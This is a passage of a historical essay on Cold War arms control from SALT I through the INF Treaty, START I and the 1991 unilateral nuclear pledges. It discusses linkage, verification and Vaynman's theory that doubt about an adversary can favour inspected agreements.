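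By August 1968 Washington and Moscow had agreed to begin talks. Kosygin (1968), the Soviet premier, wrote to Washington suggesting a joint announcement on 22 August and talks in Geneva from 30 September, covering both offensive missiles and defences against them. The Foreign Service Journal (2008) recounts that on the evening of 19 August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Johnson an invitation to visit the Soviet Union. The next evening Dobrynin came to the White House to say that Soviet forces were entering Czechoslovakia, where the government had been relaxing communist rule. According to a newspaper report in the CIA's *From Washington Post, Friday, 23 Aug 1968* (1968), the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, was telling a Democratic Party committee at the same time to expect early talks on strategic arms.

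Johnson called off the announcement. Moscow evidently saw no contradiction between invading an ally and opening talks, and it remained interested in a summit that autumn. Johnson's officials argued over whether to hold one, and the president-elect, Richard Nixon, opposed it. Miller writes that Nixon, once in office, first wanted to slow things down while he reviewed the subject. Talks opened in November 1969, more than a year late, with Soviet troops still in Czechoslovakia. The invasion led Johnson to cancel in August, but the change of president caused a good part of the delay.

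Nixon entered the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) wanting an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system with 12 major sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for the first phase only because the vice-president broke a tie. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, this vote changed minds in the Pentagon. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and his deputy, David Packard, had opposed a tight limit on ABMs. Now that Congress was unlikely to pay for more than two sites, they preferred to hold the Soviet Union to the same number. In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet side accepted the idea at once.

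The two men then reconsidered. Congress seemed readier to pay for defences around missile fields, so in 1971 the Pentagon pressed for an American advantage of four sites to one. Moscow insisted on equality. Offensive missiles were harder to agree on, because the Soviet Union wanted a treaty on ABMs alone, while the Americans also wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. In May 1971 the governments agreed on a framework that combined an ABM treaty with "certain measures" on offensive weapons.

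North Vietnam launched a large offensive in March 1972, and on 8 May Nixon announced that the US Navy was mining Haiphong, the port through which most Soviet supplies arrived. He was due in Moscow two weeks later. The Soviet leaders protested but received him, and on 26 May he and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles.

### What the agreements limited

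The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, reduced to one in 1974, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at a site, far fewer than a national defence would have needed. The limit was based on the idea that if one country could shield its cities, its rival would have a reason to build enough extra missiles to get through. The treaty had no end date, but a party could withdraw if it judged that its "supreme interests" were at stake, and the United States eventually used that clause.

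The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, banned new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped the launch tubes on submarines. Either country could add submarine tubes up to a higher ceiling if it dismantled older launchers. The limits appear in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and the last row is the sum of two of them.

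| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, base level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, ceiling after exchanges | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Silos plus base level of submarine tubes | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The Soviet lead was smaller than it looks, because the agreement left out long-range bombers, in which the Americans were well ahead, and, as *SALT Treaties* points out, American nuclear weapons based within reach of Soviet territory. It also left out missiles on mobile launchers. The American delegation thought nobody could verify a limit on those, and according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the delegation declared it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

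The caps on launchers seem to have held. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers and 950 submarine tubes (statement reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1979). The total of 2,348 was almost exactly the same as in 1972, though the Soviet Union had replaced about 200 silos with submarine tubes.

### Multiple warheads

The agreement counted launchers because satellites could count them. It did not limit the number of warheads on a missile, and by 1972 one missile could carry several multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that could each be aimed at a different target. The United States planned to put three on each of 550 of its 1,054 ICBMs, which would raise its ICBM warheads from 1,054 to 2,154 without any new silos. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which appears to be a briefing paper for American officials, gives nearly the same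 figures. Submarine missiles could carry even more warheads.

Miller reports that between 1971 and 1980 the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the number of Soviet warheads tripled. The Soviet Union started from a much lower number, so the American lead still grew in absolute terms. The agreement did not cause this growth, since both programmes would have gone ahead without it. But because it fixed the number of launchers, each government had a strong reason to focus on the part of its force that it could still enlarge.

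MIRVs also weakened the stability that Schelling had hoped arms control would protect. Suppose that a warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at with probability p, that the attacker aims w warheads at each silo, and that each of its missiles carries m warheads. The average number of enemy missiles destroyed by each missile fired is then

(m/w)[1 − (1 − p)^w]

With an invented value of p = 0.7, the results are:

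| Warheads per missile (m) | Warheads aimed at each silo (w) | Missiles destroyed per missile fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.37 |

An attacker with single-warhead missiles uses up more missiles than it destroys, so it gains nothing by striking first. With three warheads on each missile, it can destroy more missiles than it uses, and in a crisis each side has to worry that the other has made the same calculation. This calculation applies only to missiles in silos. Miller points out that a large part of both forces, above all the submarines, would have survived any attack and could have retaliated, so the danger was limited. Schelling still took it seriously, complaining in 1985 that arms control had gone wrong because negotiators had argued about numbers of weapons and neglected how many warheads each one carried.

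Miller attributes the failure to ban MIRVs while the American ones were still new partly to Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nixon and Kissinger thought they would have to give up too much to win their support on this point. Kissinger blamed the Soviet side for preventing serious discussion, while Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, thought his own government had never been willing to negotiate seriously. Verification was also an obstacle. Coe and Vaynman cite a warning in a 1964 American paper that inspections to verify a ban on re-entry vehicles might reveal secrets of warhead design. A limit on warheads would have required on-site inspectors, which neither government was ready to accept in 1972.

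### Linkage

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, held that the United States should tie arms control to Soviet conduct elsewhere, a policy known as linkage. Moscow wanted an agreement, so Washington could offer progress in the talks as a reward for Soviet restraint and withhold it as a penalty. Miller writes that supporters of linkage thought that if Soviet leaders valued arms control, the prospect of losing it would give them a reason to show restraint.

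Johnson's decision in 1968 to postpone arms talks after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia was an early use of what was later called linkage. It failed as a penalty, since the Soviet army stayed in Czechoslovakia and the talks began anyway. The delay also gave the United States time to advance its MIRV programme, which had begun flight tests that August and was much harder to stop by the time the delegations met.

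In 1969 Nixon and Kissinger deliberately applied linkage, hoping that the offer of nuclear talks would induce Moscow to press North Vietnam to settle. The offer failed to do so, and Cameron reports that bombing, operations in Cambodia and a secret alert of American nuclear forces also achieved little. By late 1970 Vietnam was going badly and Nixon needed a success somewhere, so the White House sped up SALT instead of holding the talks back until Moscow helped, as linkage called for.

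In May 1972 the provocation came from the United States, when Nixon mined the main port of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Soviet government had earlier delayed talks because of Vietnam, and if it had still practised linkage it would have cancelled the summit, but it went ahead with the meeting.

Defenders of linkage can cite 1972 as its great success, but the episode is better evidence that a government will overlook a provocation when it wants an agreement badly enough. Brezhnev had a lot to lose by then. The West German parliament was about to vote on a treaty accepting the post-war borders in Europe, and Nixon had visited Beijing in February, so a quarrel might have pushed the Americans closer to China. Defenders can argue that Moscow put up with the mining because Washington had tied so much of what Moscow wanted to good relations. There is some truth in this, but Kissinger had sought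 Soviet help in ending the war, and what he got was Soviet patience while the United States escalated it.

Miller thinks linkage is "an unavoidable political fact" in the United States, whether or not a president adopts it, because a Soviet invasion leads the evening news, voters become angry and senators notice. This fits both 1968 and 1979, when American presidents put agreements aside after Soviet troops crossed a border. Brezhnev, by contrast, faced no election in 1972 and didn't need Senate approval. But the Paris summit of 1960 collapsed because Khrushchev was angry about an American spy plane, so tension can stop agreements without democratic politics.

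When the superpowers signed the SALT agreements in May 1972, the war in Vietnam was at one of its most violent stages, but in Europe they were getting on better than at any time since 1945. They had reached an agreement on Berlin with Britain and France the previous September, and people were already calling the thaw détente. The historian Mark Rice places SALT in the midst of détente, while the Arms Control Association writes of severe tensions, and both descriptions are fair. The signing shows that a war between one superpower and the other's ally did not prevent a binding limit, but it does not show that a limit would have been possible if relations had been bad everywhere.

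### Competing by treaty

Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, argues that American leaders used the SALT negotiations to compete with the Soviet Union. They sought limits where the Soviets were ahead or likely to pull ahead, and kept their freedom where American technology was better. SALT capped launchers, which Moscow was adding quickly, but did not limit accurate guidance or MIRVs, where the United States led. Laird told Nixon privately that under the agreement the United States could "still keep ahead" at very little cost.

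ABMs fit the argument less simply. Maurer, who also wrote *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that Laird and Packard believed American defensive technology was potentially far superior, but agreed to limits because Congress would not fund it. They insisted on keeping a test programme, permission to research new kinds of defence, and the withdrawal clause, so that a later government could resume the race. Smith and William Rogers, the secretary of state, supported the same treaty because they thought ABMs dangerous and wanted the limits to last. These officials agreed on the text but left their disagreement about its purpose to later presidents.

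The United States meant the agreements as a way of winning, and Moscow may have signed them because it expected to win too. It secured a higher number of launchers and a halt to American missile defences. It also gained recognition as an equal, which Cameron, following the historian Vladislav Zubok, thinks it prized. Its larger missiles could carry more warheads once it learned to make MIRVs, and by June 1979 it had put MIRVs on 608 ICBMs and 144 submarine missiles. Maurer concedes that Soviet advantages in scale offset American improvements for a time.

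His evidence is strongest on what American officials said to one another. Those statements need some care, because Nixon had to win over a sceptical Pentagon, and presenting the agreement as a competitive gain was a good way to do it. Laird and the Joint Chiefs made their support for SALT conditional on a broad programme of new weapons. Still, the government did go ahead with a new submarine missile, a new bomber and a new ICBM.

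Cameron accepts most of this but argues more broadly that the superpowers used arms control to contain threats to an order that suited them both. These threats included the future of Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons and unrest among their own allies and citizens. New American weapons reassured NATO governments that might otherwise have built their own. The argument explains the NPT better than SALT, where his own narrative is mostly about American politics. The backlash against the Vietnam War had made Congress unwilling to pay for an arms race, so an agreement was the only way left to restrain the Soviet build-up. It also helped Nixon, who was seeking re-election as a peacemaker.

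The war thus pushed Washington towards a treaty with the Soviet Union, which was arming North Vietnam. Neither the motive Cameron describes nor the one Maurer describes depends on low tension, which is some reason to expect that agreements and tension can vary separately.

### SALT II and the Senate

The Interim Agreement was meant to hold until the two governments could negotiate a permanent one. They took seven years to agree on the SALT II treaty, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It set equal ceilings for both sides. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* lists the main ceiling as 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, of which no more than 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers that day, so it would have had to scrap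 about a hundred, but it had only 752 missiles with MIRVs and could have added many more.

Carter never got the treaty through the Senate, where 34 votes out of 100 are enough to block one. The treaty was in trouble well before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, which is usually given as the reason it failed. Carter asked the Senate to put it aside the following January. Conservatives had already objected that it did nothing to reduce the size of the Soviet missile force. In March 1979, three months before the signing, the Committee on the Present Danger, a group campaigning against the treaty, published a poll. Of the respondents who had an opinion, 71 per cent opposed the treaty or wanted more protection for American interests before they would support it. Of all those polled, 20 per cent supported it. The poll deserves some suspicion because it came from an opponent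 and combined two different answers, but Miller says that senators who favoured the treaty were glad to avoid a vote.

Then in the autumn the administration announced that there was a Soviet army brigade in Cuba. The brigade had been there for years, but its presence became a crisis because the political climate had changed. Frank Church, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, faced a difficult re-election in Idaho and took a hard public line on the brigade. The dispute delayed the treaty by weeks when there was no time to spare.

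Miller argues that domestic obstacles have limited arms control at least as much as anything else. A president must first get his own departments to agree, and Carter thought SALT II had taken as much negotiation in Washington as with Moscow. He must also satisfy the military, because the Senate listens to it. Elections interrupt negotiations, and a new administration takes about a year to form its own policy. Miller estimates that as many as two years in every four may be bad for negotiating.

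SALT II was nearly complete in 1976, but President Gerald Ford was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination. He put the treaty on hold and stopped using the word "détente", a decision he later regretted. In March 1977 Carter surprised Moscow with a proposal far more ambitious than the terms under discussion. Soviet officials told the Americans privately that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" for the earlier terms and could not easily abandon them. During these delays, Soviet conduct in Africa and Asia steadily eroded American goodwill. Had the treaty reached the Senate in 1976, it would have faced a much less hostile public than it did in 1979.

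Miller blames the failure of SALT II on the dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In his account, events abroad affect Congress through public opinion, so tension and domestic politics are parts of one explanation. His evidence shows that the same rise in tension can have different effects, depending on whether it comes before or after the vote on a treaty. His case is also one-sided, as he admits, because almost nothing was known in 1984 about the politics of arms control inside the Soviet government.

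Coe and Vaynman object that apparent disputes over domestic politics are often about cheating. Hawks and doves disagreed about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much it would matter. Thorough inspections could have settled the argument, but they would also have exposed military secrets. Coe and Vaynman cite a study finding that the Senate debate on SALT II centred on whether the government could detect violations. Concern about cheating explains some of the opposition, but not that of senators who disliked what the treaty permitted, which inspections could not have changed.

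The Senate never approved the SALT II treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union informally observed its limits for six years, including some of the worst of the rivalry. Carter said that the United States would keep to the terms as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan, who had campaigned against Carter's arms control policy, continued the arrangement after he took office in 1981. The ceilings were high enough that keeping to them was fairly easy, and abandoning them carried a risk, because the Soviet Union could have put more warheads on its many large missiles. Reagan gave up the commitment in 1986, after relations had begun to improve and he had held his first summit with a Soviet leader.

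## From the 1983 war scare to the INF Treaty and START, 1981–1991

When Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, Soviet troops had been fighting in Afghanistan for a year and SALT II had no prospect of passing the Senate. The sharpest dispute of his first term was over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), missiles that can cross a continent but not an ocean. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had begun replacing its older intermediate-range missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile and accurate and carried three warheads instead of one.

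In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe from December 1983 and to offer negotiations in the meantime. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the planned numbers as 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles. According to Brookings (2016), NATO wanted the missiles as leverage in the talks and, if the talks failed, to fill a gap it saw in its options for nuclear escalation.

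On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. He was offering missiles not yet in Europe for hundreds already in service. Moscow proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft for each side, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total.

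Some American officials liked the zero option for its effect on the public. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, quotes Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, suggesting that the administration might need "a bold plan, sweeping in nature, to capture world opinion". Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, thought the zero option could not be a basis for negotiation. Reagan detested nuclear weapons, and Granieri argues that he made the offer sincerely. The president quite possibly hoped for an agreement that several of his advisers expected Moscow to refuse. In 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise, but both governments rejected it.

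### The scare of 1983

In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union "the focus of evil in the modern world". Two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences meant to make nuclear missiles useless. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer.

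According to the account that long dominated the literature, nervous Soviet leaders mistook Able Archer for preparations for a real attack. Historians still disagree about how high in the Soviet hierarchy the alarm reached. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, point out that the Soviet General Staff's archives remain closed, so historians cannot use its records to settle the question.

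The first American missiles arrived that month. On 23 November the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks, and there were no INF negotiations in 1984. Some coordination continued, since both governments still observed the SALT II ceilings and agreed in July 1984 to add fax machines to the hotline. But they made no progress on new binding limits during the worst year of tension since the Cuban missile crisis.

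US-Soviet relations began to improve before Mikhail Gorbachev, a reformer, came to power in March 1985. That January, George Shultz, Haig's successor, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to resume talks, covering INF, strategic weapons and space defences together. Some historians think Reagan brought this about by softening his policy after the 1983 scare and with an election approaching. Granieri replies that Reagan had always meant to build up first and negotiate afterwards, and that he had written to Brezhnev in 1981 proposing a dialogue.

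### From Geneva to Washington

Gorbachev thought the arms race was dangerous and was ruining the Soviet economy. He met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages by 2000, beginning with the removal of INF from Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton trace this plan to the General Staff and its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. Its drafters thought the chance of American acceptance was close to zero and were after propaganda value, much as some of Weinberger's colleagues had been in 1981. If Washington did accept, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than its drafters did, and Reagan took it more seriously than nearly all of his officials and allies.

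At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to keep no INF missiles in Europe and at most 100 INF warheads each elsewhere. Gorbachev also stopped insisting that British and French weapons count toward the limits. But he would sign only if Reagan accepted limits on SDI in the same package, and Reagan refused.

Gorbachev separated the two subjects four months later. Soviet scientists had persuaded him and his circle that SDI was unlikely to work. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev needed a separate INF agreement soon if he hoped to sign a strategic arms treaty with Reagan, because American elections were coming and the Republican right was strong. The Politburo approved this the next day. Reagan also needed a success. His officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and given the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, and in December 1986 he wrote in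 his diary that 60 per cent of Americans did not think he was telling the truth about it.

The most contested concession was to include the Oka (SS-23), a new missile that the Soviet Union had tested only to 400 kilometres. The treaty would cover ranges from 500 kilometres, but Shultz insisted. Gorbachev agreed in April and kept Akhromeyev out of the meeting until after he had agreed. Sergey Sokolov, the defence minister, called the decision a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot landed a light aircraft in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss Sokolov. Shultz had some reason to insist, because Soviet papers from October 1987 put the range of a modified Oka at up to 600 kilometres and advised against telling the Americans.

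In July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide. West Germany promised in August to scrap its own 72 Pershing IA missiles, which Moscow had wanted the treaty to cover. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

### What the treaty required

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Each government had three years to destroy the ones it had. Savranskaya and Blanton give the numbers destroyed.

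| | Intermediate range (over 1,000 km) | Shorter range (500–1,000 km) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |
| Both | 1,566 | 1,126 | 2,692 |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and a larger share of them carried several warheads. But Soviet officers who supported the treaty thought the American Pershing II was the most dangerous weapon on either side, because it could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Both countries could remove and keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles they destroyed. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft.

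Inspectors first checked the declared numbers at each base. They watched the destruction of missiles, confirmed that bases had closed, and could make a limited number of short-notice visits each year. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a Soviet officer as saying that American teams carried out 108 inspections in the first six weeks.

Each side could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. Up to 30 Americans lived at the gates of the plant at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s and still built the SS-25, a long-range missile permitted by the treaty. Part of the SS-25 looked like part of the SS-20 from the outside, so a banned missile could have left the factory disguised as a legal one. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made Pershing motors. The monitoring lasted 13 years and ended on schedule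 on 31 May 2001, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001).

### Why Moscow let inspectors in

The United States had proposed inspections on Soviet territory for more than 30 years before Moscow first agreed to them in the Stockholm Document of September 1986, an agreement among 35 states about military exercises. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, states had to announce large exercises 42 days ahead. Any state could send a team of four officers to check one, and the host could not refuse. A state could inspect the same country outside its alliance only once a year, and only five inspections took place under the agreement in 1987. Still, the agreement opened Soviet territory to foreign officers before the INF Treaty did.

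Soviet politics explains part of the change. Gorbachev was relaxing secrecy at home, and he wanted an agreement badly enough to overrule his generals. He also seems to have been less afraid of what inspectors would find. Khrushchev had worried that they would discover Soviet weakness, but Gorbachev had come to doubt that anyone meant to attack. Anatoly Chernyaev, one of his advisers, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally".

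A complete ban was also easier to check than a limit. If each side may keep 100 missiles, an inspector who finds one learns little, but under a ban a single missile proves a violation. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the agreement needed less openness to catch cheating. That openness also exposed less that would be useful in a war, because inspectors would mainly see weapons that both sides were about to destroy.

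The United States scaled back its inspection demands when Moscow stopped refusing them. The long Soviet refusal had hidden how little intrusion Washington would itself accept. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the Soviet Union announced in March 1987 that it would accept inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than the Americans were then willing to allow at their own sites. According to the State Department, however, Moscow had accepted only some of the detailed American plan in principle by July. The final treaty limited short-notice inspections to listed sites. Reagan's administration told the Senate that the rules would protect "sensitive intelligence and defense facilities" in the United States and allied countries.

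Washington also needed inspections for political reasons. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a sceptical 1988 article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that Reagan had to include inspectors in his own treaty because he had spent years telling the public that earlier ones were unverifiable. That would explain why the inspections were so prominent, but not why Moscow agreed to them.

### Was 1987 a year of rivalry or a thaw?

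The INF Treaty is a strong example of rivals agreeing to intrusive limits if tension was still high when Reagan and Gorbachev signed it. If relations had already improved, it fits the view that good relations make agreements possible. Vaynman's chapter on the treaty is titled "Agreement at the Height of Tension", but Savranskaya and Blanton describe a process of learning and growing trust in which the perceived American threat had faded by early 1987.

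| | Evidence of intense rivalry | Evidence of a thaw |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | About 100,000 Soviet troops were still fighting rebels whom the United States armed | Gorbachev wanted to leave, and announced a withdrawal in February 1988 |
| Military spending | American spending had roughly doubled in dollars since 1980; Gorbachev did not announce large Soviet cuts until December 1988 | American budgets had stopped growing in real terms after 1985 |
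| American assessments | The CIA's deputy director expected a renewed Soviet challenge | Reagan and Shultz thought Gorbachev was someone they could deal with |
| Soviet assessments | Generals opposed the concessions; Gorbachev had called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple" | Fear of SDI had faded, and some advisers no longer expected an attack |
| Other conduct | Republicans stopped a plan for Gorbachev to address Congress | The leaders had met three times in just over two years, and Moscow had freed the dissident Andrei Sakharov |

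Assessments by American officials are the best evidence for Vaynman's argument. Two weeks before the signing, Gates (1987), in *Gorbachev's Gameplan*, told the president that the Soviet reforms were a "breathing space" before a further military build-up. Reagan approved a recommendation that he read the memorandum just before the summit, according to the State Department's *Soviet Union, October 1986–January 1989*. Gates was wrong, but he was the CIA's leading Soviet specialist and the evidence available in 1987 did not refute him. That year a private task force found progress on human rights but no significant reduction in existing Soviet commitments abroad, according to the EastWest Institute's *How Should America Respond to Gorbachev's Challenge?*

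The evidence for a thaw is partly circular, as it was in 1963, because Gorbachev's concessions on missiles made the treaty possible and the summits were largely about arms control. The other evidence is Sakharov's release, the fading of Soviet fear and Reagan's more conciliatory tone. Most of the strongest evidence came after the treaty, including the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 of a cut of half a million troops.

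December 1987 was nevertheless much less dangerous than November 1983. No crisis was under way, the leaders were talking regularly, and neither expected the other to attack soon. The Soviet Union had walked out of the INF talks when tension was at its height. Some of the disagreement arises because tension and distrust are different. A government can stop fearing an attack and still suspect the other side of planning to cheat, which was roughly the American position in 1987. The treaty came early in a thaw, when neither side yet regarded the rivalry as over. It is therefore weaker evidence than SALT that rivals can reach agreement under high tension, but good evidence that they can do so without trust.

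### Vaynman's theory of doubt

Vaynman (2026) argues that American doubt about Gorbachev helped make the treaty possible. She begins with an adversary whose incentive to break an agreement may be high or low. The other government cannot see which it is, so it assigns a probability p to a high incentive. At p = 0.9 it is fairly sure it faces a cheater, and at p = 0.1 it is fairly sure it does not.

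Uncertainty is greatest at p = 0.5, where either guess is wrong half the time. The best guess is "cheater" at 0.9 and the opposite at 0.1, and in both cases it is wrong one time in ten. The variance p(1 − p), a common measure of uncertainty, is 0.09 at both of those values and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5.

Upheaval in an adversary's domestic politics can make a government less certain of its view of that adversary, whether it was trusting or distrustful. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass unrest gives outsiders reason to think their old judgement may be out of date, without showing what the new policy will be. A government that was 90 per cent sure of facing a cheater may now be 60 per cent sure. It still thinks cheating more likely than not, but an agreement has become worth trying.

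In her theory, upheaval can lead to an agreement in two ways. Governments that had expected cooperation and relied on informal restraint hedge by writing down an agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Governments that had expected cheating and had no agreement become willing to risk one, but only with intensive inspections.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two paths lead to different kinds of agreement. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state and an arms race is worth 0. With informal restraint, the state loses 10 if the adversary cheats. A lightly monitored agreement costs 1 to run and reduces that loss to 5, because cheating comes to light sooner. An inspected agreement costs 3, including the secrets that inspectors see, but it exposes cheating at once, so the state merely finds itself back in the arms race. The expected values are

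- informal restraint: 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p
- light monitoring: 10(1 − p) − 5p − 1 = 9 − 15p
- inspections: 10(1 − p) − 3 = 7 − 10p
- arms race: 0

| Belief that the adversary will cheat (p) | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Inspections | Arms race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | 0 | Informal restraint |
| 0.3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 | Light monitoring |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Inspections |
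| 0.9 | −8 | −4.5 | −2 | 0 | Arms race |

A friendly state whose belief moves from 0.1 to 0.3 should hedge, and a hostile state whose belief moves from 0.9 to 0.6 should take the risk. Vaynman's own model is more elaborate because both sides bargain over how much monitoring to have.

If she is right, formal agreements should be most common when governments are unsure of each other, and rare among both confirmed enemies and confident friends. Someone who compared only very hostile periods with very friendly ones might find few agreements in either and conclude that relations made no difference. The theory also implies that rivals can sign a treaty with inspections without first becoming friendly, and that a change inside one country may prompt them to do so. Her statistical tests on past agreements also support the link with domestic upheaval.

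The INF negotiations fit Vaynman's account. On 10 September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to decide how much verification to demand, and Vaynman reports that they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. In December 1986 Gorbachev's advisers had likewise been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran scandal and the Republican losses in the midterm elections meant for American policy. If the two sides had trusted each other a great deal, such elaborate inspections would be hard to explain.

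The earlier Soviet successions complicate the idea that a change of leader opens the way to agreement even when nobody knows what the new leader wants. Brezhnev died in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. By that logic the first two successions should have helped, but the talks collapsed under Andropov and did not resume until the end of Chernenko's short rule. Vaynman treats Gorbachev's arrival as different from the others, and it plainly was. But if only a leader like Gorbachev has this effect, his policies may explain more than the uncertainty he created does.

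It is also hard to say what "the American belief" was. Gates was confident that Gorbachev had not changed his aims, while Reagan was hopeful. Weinberger supported the INF Treaty but clashed with Shultz over Soviet policy until Weinberger resigned in November 1987. A government divided between confident optimists and confident pessimists differs somewhat from one that gives even odds, although it may behave similarly when both factions can accept inspections.

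The two accounts are partly compatible. American doubt explains why Washington demanded so much inspection, and Gorbachev's declining fear explains why Moscow accepted it. If so, his arrival contributed to both the thaw and the treaty, as the quarrel with China may have done in 1963.

### The last agreements of the Cold War

The inspection system became a model for two larger treaties. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in November 1990, allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact each 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The limits mainly constrained the Soviet side, which had far more of most of these weapons. The two alliances had negotiated over troops in Central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement.

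CFE was signed after relations had been transformed. Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe in 1989, Germany had reunited, and the Warsaw Pact would dissolve within a year. Cooperation was still incomplete. Before the signing, the Soviet military moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply, and afterwards it tried to exempt three army divisions by assigning them to the navy. Western governments held up ratification until Moscow gave way on the divisions in June 1991.

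Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) on 31 July 1991, after nine years of negotiation. Each side could keep up to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying up to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, and inspectors could check how many warheads were on a missile. SALT had been unable to limit warheads directly. The main obstacle to START had been SDI. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* predicted that Moscow would insist on clear limits on missile defence before committing to cuts. Moscow dropped that demand in 1989, and in 1991 it declared only that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

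An American estimate from late 1988, in the CIA's *At Cold War's End*, had attributed the Soviet concessions to economic trouble, which made Gorbachev need calm relations and gave the West leverage. That explanation fits START better than the idea that a shared fear of war moved two equals. But American intelligence was still divided in 1989, when some analysts saw the changes in Soviet policy as largely tactical, according to an estimate reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

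In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. Bush and his advisers feared that Moscow might lose control of its smaller nuclear weapons, thousands of which were spread across the republics. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical ones from its ships and take its bombers off alert, and he asked Moscow to respond. Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later.

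These were unilateral promises with no treaty and no inspectors, so they rank below binding limits. They removed more kinds of weapon in a week than negotiators had managed in years. Vaynman's theory predicts informal restraint between governments that are confident of each other's intentions, and Bush was by then fairly confident of Gorbachev's. But the Soviet state was breaking up, and by her reasoning this should have led Washington to ask for at least a lightly monitored agreement. Speed probably mattered more, since the Soviet government might have fallen before negotiations finished. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, and because the pledges included no verification, outsiders have never been able to establish how fully Russia carried them out.

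## Agreements that failed while relations were good, 1992–2008

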